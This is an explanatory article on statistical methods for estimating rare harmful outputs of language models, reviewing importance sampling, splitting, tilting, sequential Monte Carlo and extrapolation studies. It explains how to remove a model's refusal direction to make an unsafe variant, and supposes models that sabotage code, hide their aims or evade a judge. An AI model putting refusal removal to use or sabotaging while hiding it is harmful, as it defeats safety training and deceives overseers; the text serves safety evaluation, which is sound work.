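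The walk samples from q(x) = p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z. The constant Z cancels in the walk but is still needed for the weights, because the weight of a failing input is Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T). Z equals the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over the original distribution, and also 1 divided by the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the inputs the walk visits. Either average can be hard to measure. In the first average, a few inputs with very high logits can contribute most of the total, and ordinary samples seldom include them. In the second, the largest contributions come from low-logit inputs, which the walk seldom visits. A low temperature T makes both problems worse, but a high one leaves few failures to count.

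Successive inputs in a walk differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps contain much less information than a thousand independent draws. If two groups of failing inputs have little in common, a walk that reaches one may not reach the other in its allotted steps, because it would have to pass through many inputs with low target logits.

### How Wu and Hilton tested the two algorithms

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They paired each model with eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Python tokens ending in a colon, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in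 a hundred thousand. They developed the methods on four distributions and settled every detail before running them on the other four.

Ground truth came from 2³² runs, and each method could use about 2¹⁶. Parulekar and Liu later measured the running time on the two-layer model as a little over a minute per target token for ITGIS and a little over two minutes for MHIS.

Scoring the estimates is harder than it sounds. With ordinary squared error, a method could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about a one-in-a-billion event and lose almost nothing. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

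loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, because underestimating by a given factor gives a higher loss than overestimating by that factor. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone who is unsure of p minimizes their expected loss by reporting their expected value of p.

The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and both algorithms return zero whenever they find no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. This turns a zero estimate into b, which is usually a small positive number. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method, model and distribution, using leave-one-out cross-validation, so each token was scored with values fitted on all the others.

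The correction also sets the test's baseline, because a method that always gave zero would, after correction, give the same constant for every token. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a log scale across the range, the best constant would be about one in a million, with an average loss of about 2.4. Plain sampling does barely better than a constant in this test. ITGIS and MHIS both had lower losses than the constant and the activation methods that Wu and Hilton also tried. ITGIS was more accurate on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center thinks this is because larger models are less well described by linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens.

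I would be careful about treating these scores as a measure of how accurate the raw estimates were. The correction uses the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a developer estimating the risk of a real catastrophe would not have. A method whose estimates were all exactly a thousand times too low would score perfectly, because the fit would choose a = 1,000. If a method gives zero mainly for the rarest tokens, the fit can also set b to a typical probability for those tokens, which turns a failed search into a reasonable estimate.

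Parulekar and Liu scored the same methods without any correction, using the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and can be set to treat overestimates and underestimates about equally. On that setting, an error of a factor of ten in either direction costs about 3. By my calculation from their formula, an estimate of zero costs about 30 when the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 when it is one in a hundred thousand. Their average losses over the eight distributions were:

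| Layers in the model | ITGIS | MHIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 225 | 456 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 |

The pattern agrees with Wu and Hilton's, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. But the losses are so large that both methods must often have given zero, or close to it, for tokens that were not especially rare by the test's standards. Errors of a factor of ten or a hundred could not produce such losses, and neither could zeros on one-in-a-billion tokens alone, which each give a loss of 30. If the true probabilities were spread evenly over the powers of ten, a method that always gave zero would have an average loss of roughly 700, so ITGIS may have done little better than that on the four-layer model.

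The absolute scores depend heavily on the penalty Parulekar and Liu chose for an estimate of zero. Without the correction, both algorithms did worse than the best activation method at every model size, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. I think the uncorrected scores are more relevant to someone who needs a usable estimate and has no ground truth to correct it with.

### What the test leaves out

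Wu and Hilton's inputs are much simpler than real prompts. Their "English" distribution picks each word independently, so each input is a string of unrelated words. ITGIS requires this independence, which also makes MHIS much easier to run. The Alignment Research Center suggests drawing inputs from a separate generative model, which would allow realistic text. Importance sampling would still need the probability p(x) of each input, which a language model can supply for the text it generates. No formula gives p(x) for a collection of real user queries, so a tester would first have to fit a model to the queries and accept its errors.

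The target events are also far simpler than a real catastrophe. The logit of a single token is a convenient guide for the search because it rises smoothly as the input gets closer to producing that token. A harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and many actions, and has no single logit to follow. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends the random-walk approach to complete responses, using a chosen function of the response to steer sampling towards unusual ones. Parulekar and Liu point out that this means generating full texts repeatedly, which takes much more computation than reading off a single logit.

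ITGIS and MHIS are fairly basic importance sampling methods, and the Alignment Research Center says more advanced ones might have performed better. It didn't try any because it was more interested in methods that don't need to find a failure. All importance sampling methods need to find inputs that cause the failure, and these are the same kind of inputs that adversarial training uses.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

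Multilevel splitting is another way to find rare failures, and it doesn't require a proposal distribution. It breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their probabilities. Failure A from the twelve-feature example shows how. The levels are the number of features from 1 to 6 that are on:

| Number of features 1 to 6 that are on | Probability | Probability given the previous level |
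| --- | --- | --- |
| at least 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| at least 2 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| at least 3 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| at least 4 | 0.0013 | 0.080 |
| at least 5 | 0.000055 | 0.043 |
| all 6 | 0.000001 | 0.018 |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to one in a million, but even the least likely step has a probability of about 1 in 55. A thousand inputs at each level would be enough to roughly estimate the probability of each step.

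Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the method to neural networks. Their examples include a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions and an image classifier that might mislabel a slightly altered picture of a digit. They needed a score s(x) that measures how close the network is to failing on input x and reaches zero when it fails. For the classifier, the score is the largest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the right one.

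Their version chooses the levels as it goes. It draws N inputs from the original distribution, scores them, and sets the first level so that a fixed fraction, say the top tenth, lies above it. It discards the inputs below that level and copies the others at random until there are N again. Many of these are duplicates, so it moves each one with a short Metropolis–Hastings walk that rejects any step falling below the current level. The resulting inputs follow the original distribution restricted to scores above that level. The procedure repeats until the level reaches zero, and the estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each level.

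For an event with probability one in a billion, keeping the top tenth of inputs at each stage takes nine stages. With a thousand inputs and ten moves per input at each stage after the first, this requires about 81,000 model runs. Under ideal conditions the relative error would be about 28%, and plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match it. Those conditions include enough moves for the copied inputs to become independent of one another, which might take far more than ten.

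The true probability may be exactly zero, in which case the levels would rise forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product drops below a chosen threshold and give an estimate of zero. Continuing could only have produced an estimate below the threshold, but the true probability may still be above it, because the walk may have missed inputs that cause the failure.

Splitting offers some protection against missed routes that importance sampling lacks. It begins with inputs from the original distribution and is designed to keep them in their original proportions at each level. If the score rises steadily towards both A and B, most of the surviving inputs will be on their way to B, since B is ten times more likely. The protection fails if the score doesn't rise along one of the routes before the failure occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains an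 exact 20-digit code, and an input with 19 correct digits gets the same score as one with none. Splitting would discard partial matches as readily as other inputs and have to find the whole code by luck. The Alignment Research Center says more generally that splitting could be adapted to its test but would still have to search for inputs that cause the failure.

### Splitting with access only to a model's answers

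Splitting is hard to apply to text because it relies on small changes having small effects, and changing one token can change a prompt's meaning completely. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply it to a model's activations instead of its inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) still applies splitting to inputs, but generates each prompt from a short list of random numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into a point for each position in the prompt, in the embedding space of a second, openly available model. (An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a token.) Each position is filled by the token whose embedding is closest to its point. Splitting then operates on the random numbers, which can change by small amounts.

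The method needs only the tested model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They measured wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers and, in the open-weight models, endless repetition. An answer's length is a natural score for splitting, since a very long answer is partway to an extremely long one. Many catastrophes have no such scale, and with a detector that gives only yes or no, the method would have no way to rank the other answers by how close they came to failure.

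Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. A budget that small limits precision. Two stages of 100 evaluations, each keeping the top tenth, would estimate a 1% probability with a relative error of at least 42%. The estimates also changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under a common set of prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in use.

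## Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling can also help when the query is fixed and the harmful answer is rare. The tester draws answers from a second model that gives harmful ones more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second.

Language models suit the technique because they supply both probabilities exactly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it, and a model computes these token probabilities as it runs.

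Suppose a model refuses a harmful request almost every time, but once in 10,000 tries it opens with "Here are", and a fifth of the answers with that opening are harmful. The query risk is then 2 in 100,000. A less safe version opens with "Here are" half the time and is otherwise identical. About 50 of every 500 answers sampled from it are harmful, and each of these gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives 2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 2.8 million answers to get the same relative error.

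Real pairs of models differ in many places besides the opening, which is where most of the difficulty comes from.

### Building the less safe model

In work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Angell and colleagues make the second model by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. They mainly use a "refusal direction", a direction in the activations that largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

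To find it, they run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record the activations just before each answer begins. For each layer and token position, they subtract the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and rescale the result to length 1, which gives one candidate direction. They test the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind. They keep one that, when removed, makes the model comply with harmful requests but hardly changes its answers to harmless ones, and, when added, makes the model refuse harmless requests.

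Steering then replaces the activations h, at every layer and every token, with

h − λ(r·h)r.

Here r is the refusal direction and r·h measures how far h points along it. Setting λ to 1 removes that component, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged. Angell and colleagues often use a value in between. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the steered model further from the original and makes the importance weights more variable.

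For other kinds of failure, they add a direction instead of removing one. To make a model more sycophantic, for instance, they collect answers under a system prompt that encourages flattery and under an ordinary one. They subtract the average activations for the second set from the average for the first, then add a multiple of the result to the model's activations as it runs.

Two more settings bring the steered model back towards the original. The first is mixing. At each token, the proposal draws from

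(1 − α) × (steered model's probabilities) + α × (original model's probabilities).

The second is switching, where the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest.

That leaves three numbers to choose: the steering strength λ, the mixing share α and the switching point. Nobody can sample directly from the ideal proposal, which would produce only harmful responses, so Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest, using a standard technique called the cross-entropy method:

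1. Take a tenth of the queries and generate responses to them, with randomly chosen settings for each response.
2. Have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the random mixture of settings.
4. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute the weighted average of log q(x) over the harmful responses, where q(x) is the probability that those settings give to response x. Keep the combination with the highest average.

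One batch of responses is enough to score every combination of settings in the grid. The logarithm also makes the choice fairly cautious, because a combination that gives almost no probability to some harmful response in the batch gets a very low score. But harmful responses that aren't in the batch don't affect the scores. If the batch contains no harmful responses, every combination scores zero and the method can't choose between them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) raises this objection, noting that getting the first examples of the event can itself be a rare-event problem.

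Angell and colleagues then use the chosen settings for every query. For each query, they draw 1,000 responses from the proposal, judge whether each is harmful, and average the weights of all 1,000, counting harmless responses as zero.

### Why long responses make the weights unstable

The weight of a response has one factor for every token, and steering changes probabilities throughout a response, including choices between equally harmless wordings. Suppose that at every position the original model finds two tokens equally likely, while the steered model prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. Each factor is then either 0.91 or 1.11. That looks trivial, but the factors multiply. As *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, if the factors are independent, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared factors. Here each of those is about 1.01, so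 the average squared weight grows exponentially with length:

| Tokens in the response | Typical weight | Average squared weight | Relative error from the weights alone, with 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 500 | 0.08 | 150 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 23,000 | 480% |

The average weight is 1 at every response length, but at 1,000 tokens, half of the total weight comes from responses with weights above 150. Fewer than one in a thousand of the steered model's responses has a weight that large, so a test of 1,000 samples will usually give an estimate that is too low and also underestimate its error.

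In this example, mixing the two models half and half turns 55% into 52.5%, which reduces the error at 1,000 tokens from 480% to 11%. No factor can exceed 2, because the mixture gives every token at least half of its original probability. Over 1,000 tokens that limit is too large to be useful (2¹⁰⁰⁰), but if the mixture generates only the first ten tokens and the original model generates the rest, all later factors are exactly 1 and no weight can exceed 1,024. Switching early works well when the first few words decide whether the answer will be harmful. Otherwise the original model may go back to refusing after the switch, and few of the samples will be useful.

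*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) measured the effect of sequence length on error, using models for several datasets. Longer sequences gave clearly larger errors at most sampling budgets, although the error occasionally fell. People who train language models have the same problem and usually avoid whole-response weights, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes. They instead correct each token separately, an approximation that gives a steadier training signal but would not give the right probability for a rare event.

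This matters for current AI systems because many of them reason at length before they answer. The weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and, using a simulated user, to conversations with several turns, but they lacked the computing power to test either extension. All their results come from single requests to fairly small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

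### How well the estimates agreed with brute force

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five safety-trained models. Angell and colleagues first drew 10,000 ordinary responses to each request from each model. A small judge model, fine-tuned for the benchmark, scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The jump between one greedy answer (always taking the likeliest token) and 10,000 random ones was not peculiar to Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4:

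| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request.

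Angell and colleagues then took the 10,000 ordinary responses as ground truth and compared them with estimates from 1,000 steered responses, or in some comparisons 500. Most of the estimates were close to the ground truth. On this basis, they claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand. Plain sampling with 500 responses would miss a failure that rare about 95% of the time. For all five models, the settings picked by the cross-entropy method gave a smaller error than the other settings they tried.

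They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give sycophantic or made-up answers, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. One question was about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus". Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

The efficiency figure counts only responses. A tester also has to generate the batch used to choose the settings and compute every response's probability under both models. This extra work may matter little if judging a response takes a lot of work, because the method reduces the number of responses to judge.

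### How far down the evidence reaches

Ten thousand samples can't verify an estimate far below one in 10,000. If exactly one of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 2.5 to 560 in a million, a factor of more than 200. Agreement with brute-force sampling is a weak test at that level, because many different estimates would pass it.

Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which brute force found no harmful answer. This leaves about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 85 for Phi-4. The comparison therefore uses the fewest requests for the safest models, where the method would be most useful. The exclusion can also make correct estimates look too low. A request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, the brute-force estimate is at least 1 in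 10,000, and a correct estimate from the steered model looks at least ten times too low.

Estimates of zero were another complication, because the comparison used logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Angell and colleagues therefore raised all estimates below one in a million to one in a million. When plain sampling finds nothing on a request with a risk of one in ten thousand, the error counts as a factor of 100. It would have counted as a factor of ten if the floor had been one in a hundred thousand. The measured gap between the two methods thus depends partly on where they set the floor.

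None of this undermines the result for probabilities of around one in a thousand and above, where brute force produced ten or more failures. But the published estimates go much lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion. Plain sampling would need 200 billion responses on average to produce one such failure. By the Markov argument from the previous section, the estimate is decent evidence that the true risk is not far below 5 in a trillion, but very little evidence against a risk a thousand times higher.

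### Failures that steering may not reach

The true risk could be much higher than the estimate because the steered model may fail in different ways from the original. According to Angell and colleagues, the key challenge is to design an unsafe model that produces the same harmful behaviours as the target. Removing the refusal direction makes direct compliance common. Suppose the original model complies directly once in a million tries, but once in 100,000 tries it starts with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. Removing the refusal direction could make that second kind of answer rarer, say one in a million. A test with 1,000 steered responses would then almost certainly contain none, and the estimate would be about one in a million when the true probability was eleven times as high.

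The StrongREJECT test provides little evidence about this problem, since refusing is the safe behaviour on every one of its requests. A model might instead, very rarely, insert a deliberate security hole while doing an ordinary programming task. Steering would then have no refusal to switch off, so at best the steered model would insert the hole as often as the original does, and importance sampling would do no better than plain sampling.

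The experiments on sycophancy and hallucination show that steering can work without a refusal, but the tester needs examples of the behaviour to compute the direction. A system prompt was enough to make a model flatter people. A model that hides its aims might not respond as readily, and if it were only acting in its examples of bad behaviour, the resulting direction could be wrong. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could also produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

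Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so a company can use it on its own model, but outside testers who can reach that model only through the company's interface can't.

### Tilting the output distribution by a score

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* avoids the need for a second model. Dorman and colleagues borrow techniques that physicists and chemists use to study rare changes in molecules. They start with a numerical score φ(x) for a complete response x, and "tilt" the model's distribution towards extreme scores:

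p_λ(x) = p(x) × exp(−λφ(x))/Z(λ).

A negative λ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. With λ = −0.5, for example, if one text scores ten points more than another, the weighting multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 150. Z(λ) is the unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

They sample from the tilted distribution with a random walk through complete texts, similar to the walk through inputs in the previous section. Each step cuts the current text at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If the score changes from φ to φ′, the walk accepts the new text with probability

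min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))).

Otherwise it keeps the old one. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the original model wrote the new ending.

A single tilt covers only part of the range of scores, so Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts in each direction, gradually increasing the strength. They combined the results using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). Texts with moderately high scores appear under two neighbouring tilts, and comparing how often they appear under each gives the ratio of the two unknown constants. The constant for ordinary samples is 1, so the ratios determine the other constants. A text's final weight depends only on its score and these constants, which avoids a long product of token ratios that could become very large.

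Long texts are also a problem because the walk can change an early word only by cutting near the beginning, which discards nearly everything that made the text extreme. The new ending will probably be ordinary, so the walk will reject it. Successive texts therefore tend to share their openings for a long time, and thousands of steps may explore only a few kinds of text.

### Results on a model of children's stories

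Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros, had it write 100 more tokens, and used two scores. One was the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length and roughly tracks the school age needed to understand a text. A very high value is unwanted in a children's story, so it serves as a mild stand-in for misbehaviour. The other score was the log-probability of the text.

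For each score they generated about 4.2 million stories by plain sampling, or 420 million tokens. They gave the tilted method a similar token budget, which was enough for about 8 million steps because each step rewrites only half a story on average. They discarded the first tenth of each walk and any tilt whose separate walks disagreed too much, which left about 7 million texts.

Plain sampling found few or no stories in the extreme ranges. The tilted method produced stories in these ranges and gave estimates at densities orders of magnitude lower. Dorman and colleagues computed 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole walks 100 times. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from plain sampling.

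The confidence intervals reflect how much separate walks differ, but they don't capture errors that all the walks share. To look for such errors, Dorman and colleagues compared their estimates with estimates from the first half of each walk. Most changed little. In the tails, some changed by nearly as much as the estimate itself, and the changes ranged from slightly smaller than the half-width of the confidence interval to about equal to it. They conclude that the extreme values may still shift substantially with more steps but are probably of the right order of magnitude. That accuracy would be enough for many purposes, but there is no ground truth at these probabilities to confirm it.

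Some of the walks also got stuck when the tilt towards high readability scores was strong, ending in texts that repeat a syllable dozens of times. The model assigns these texts fairly high probability, although no person would write them. A walk that can't leave such a text won't find other kinds of extreme story. On four other prompts, the method nearly always reached further into the tails than plain sampling, but on one of them it did worse in the lower tail.

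All the experiments together used on the order of a billion tokens. Dorman and colleagues point out that Google processes about a million times as many every month, so a similar study of a commercial model would be affordable. But these experiments covered two scores on essentially one prompt with very short texts, and a safety evaluation would involve thousands of prompts and much longer answers.

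For catastrophes, the bigger obstacle is the score φ. Suppose it is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. Every step from one harmless text to another leaves φ unchanged, so the walk always accepts it. Until a harmful text turns up, the method is an inefficient form of plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues say that tilting on a yes-or-no event is not effective and suggest a smoother substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. The tester then depends on the substitute rising before the failure occurs. A count of violent words might work for threats, but it wouldn't help find a subtle flaw in a computer program.

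### Steering the sampling while the response is still growing

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of both approaches, learns the missing score. It generates many responses in parallel, one token at a time. At each step it can copy the promising ones and drop the others, using a "twist function" to score them. The ideal twist function gives the probability that the original model, continuing from a partial response, would produce the target event. Computing this exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so the method trains a neural network to approximate it.

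The weights correct for the copying and dropping, and the estimate is the product of the average weights at each step. The estimate is right on average even if the twists are bad, but bad twists make it vary widely between runs because they can cause partial responses that would have led to a failure to be dropped. The twists can also change how each token is chosen, which makes them a proposal distribution like the steered model.

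They tried this on a TinyStories model about four times as large as the one Dorman and colleagues used. The target event was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one, and it generally found none at the sample sizes in the comparison. When they used the twists only to select which partial stories to copy, the method eventually gave accurate estimates. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well gave equally accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

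The work also includes a way to check an estimate by bounding the logarithm of the probability from both sides. The sampling procedure gives the lower bound, and a second version, which starts from one genuine example of the event, gives the upper bound. If the two are close, the estimate is sound. But the example must be an exact draw from the original model's harmful responses, and testers will not normally have one for an event too rare to sample. Without one, they have only the lower bound, as with importance sampling in general.

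In a follow-up, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a proposal to keep finding bad outputs as the original model improves. Their training objective penalises the proposal for missing any kind of bad output, because finding only one easy kind would do nothing to reduce the others.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method that needs no training. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift computation towards partial responses whose activations suggest they are heading for the target event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Like the twists, this method relies on a partial response giving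 some sign of how it will end. If a response turns harmful only in its last line, the sampler has little basis for selecting it earlier.

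## Extrapolating from conditions in which failures are common

A tester can also estimate a rare failure rate by measuring how often failures occur under several conditions where they are common, fitting a curve to the results, and extending the curve to the condition of interest. The conditions might be a series of models, from a less safe one towards the original, or sets of queries of increasing size. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the measured conditions, so it isn't guaranteed to be right on average, as importance sampling is when its proposal distribution can produce every failure.

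### Blending two models

Pernice and Aranguri call their version logit path extrapolation. It needs the original model and a less safe variant of it. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and an "abliterated" copy, which is the same model without its refusal direction. To write each token, both models compute their logits, and the tester blends them:

blended logit = α × (original model's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logit).

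Setting α to 1 gives the original model, and setting it to 0 gives the less safe one. The tester samples a token from the blended logits, adds it to the text, and recomputes both models' logits.

Angell and colleagues mix their steered model with the original by averaging the two models' probabilities. Blending their logits instead can make compliance much rarer. Suppose the less safe model starts to comply half the time and the original once in a million. An equal average of their probabilities would start to comply about 25% of the time, but an equal blend of their logits would do so only about once in a thousand.

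For each harmful request, the procedure is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each value, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back towards 1 from there, drawing a larger number of responses at each value (between 13 and 100 in the experiments). Stop at the first value where none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and read off its value at α = 1.

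If fewer than two values of α produce any compliance, the method gives a default estimate of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 requests.

Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line but did not derive it. A simple model suggests why it might appear. Suppose compliance depends on a single choice between a token that begins a refusal and a token that begins an answer. The log-odds of complying are then the difference between the two tokens' blended logits, which changes linearly with α. When compliance is rare, its log-probability almost equals its log-odds, so the log-probability also falls almost linearly.

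The curve is flatter near 50%, which makes the fitted line too shallow. Suppose the less safe model complies 95% of the time and the original once in 100,000. In the single-choice model, a line through the exact rates from α = 0.2 to α = 0.5 gives an estimate of 3.4 in 100,000, about three times the true rate. Sampling also biases the estimate upward. If the true rate at some α is below 1%, a batch of 100 responses will either contain no compliance, which ends the fit, or give a rate of at least 1%, which is too high.

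### What the test on Qwen 3 4B measured

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They generated 100,000 responses to each request with the original model and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them. They kept only the requests that the model never complied with in 100 runs, and split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000.

Each estimation method was then tested on how well it separated the two groups. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a random request with a known failure gets a higher estimate than a random request without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 100 responses at every α, logit path extrapolation needed 20 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same score. Using only 10 responses per α for the initial search increased this reduction to 28 times, and varying the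 number of responses used for the fit increased it to up to 30 times.

This score measures how well a method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are, since dividing every estimate by a thousand would leave the score unchanged. Pernice and Aranguri plot the extrapolated and measured rates for some randomly chosen requests, but they give no average error. Their result therefore supports using the method to decide which requests need a larger test, but it is much weaker evidence that an estimate of one in 100,000 is right.

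Plain sampling is also especially bad at ranking requests by risk. If a request has a failure rate of one in 100,000, a thousand runs will produce no failures 99% of the time, and the request will tie with those that never fail. Any number that tends to rise with the risk would help to break the tie. Even the value of α at which compliance reaches 50% might help, though it is not a probability.

The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the fully abliterated model as its proposal, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. Every token of a blended response requires running two models, so 30 times fewer runs means only about 15 times less computation for generating text. The judge still has 30 times fewer responses to evaluate.

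### A second route to failure

The extrapolation can fail completely if the original model has a way of failing that the blend doesn't affect. Suppose that weakening the refusal produces compliance at a rate of 10^(2 − 8α) for values of α from 0.3 upwards. On a log scale, this rate follows a perfectly straight line and reaches one in a million at α = 1. Suppose also that, whatever the value of α, the model misclassifies the request as harmless and answers it once in 10,000 tries. Removing the refusal direction doesn't change how often this happens, because a request classified as harmless doesn't trigger a refusal.

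| α | Failures per million from weaker refusal | Failures per million from misreading | Total per million | Expected failures in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 398,000 | 100 | 398,000 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 63,100 | 100 | 63,200 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1,580 | 100 | 1,680 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 100 | 140 | 0.01 |
| 1 (original model) | 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.01 |

A tester with 100 runs per value would mostly see failures at α = 0.5 and below. Misreading adds at most 1% to the rate there, so the points still lie on a line. Extending that line predicts one failure in a million runs, but the true rate is 101 times higher.

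The tester could discover the bend only by measuring the failure rate at around α = 0.8, where failures occur about once in 7,000 runs. Plain sampling of the original model would take about 10,000 runs to see one on average, so checking the last part of the line requires almost as many runs as the method was supposed to save.

The estimate can also be too high. If the original model has a safeguard that starts to work only when α is close to 1, the true rate will drop below the line.

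Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the linear relation may not hold in other settings, and that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common. They suggest applying the method to any test that a model passes or fails, including whether an automated search finds a harmful response over a long conversation. For a failure such as hidden sabotage, the tester would need a variant of the model that sabotages often and for the same reasons as the original.

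### From a few queries to many

Logit path extrapolation estimates the risk of one query at a time. Jones and colleagues start from the query risks in a small evaluation set and forecast the highest risks in a much larger deployment. They assume that the m evaluation queries and the n deployment queries are independent draws from the same input distribution, so only the number of queries changes.

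Let Q(n) be the threshold that a random query's risk exceeds with probability 1/n. The riskiest 0.1% of queries have risks above Q(1,000). A deployment of n queries will contain, on average, one query with a risk above Q(n), so Q(n) is a reasonable forecast of the highest query risk in the deployment. An evaluation set of a thousand queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a poor one of Q(1,000), but no direct measurement of Q(100,000).

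They fill this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families of distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution.

Jones and colleagues convert each query risk p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a random query's score exceeds ψ then falls exponentially for large ψ:

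ln Pr[score > ψ] = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting the probability to 1/n and converting the score back into a risk gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s),

where s = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose that in an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, 1% have a risk above one in a million and 0.1% have a risk above one in ten thousand. Between these points, −ln Q(n) drops from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Reducing it by another third for each further factor of ten gives the forecasts below:

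| Number of queries n | Highest risk to expect, Q(n) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | observed |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | observed |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | forecast |

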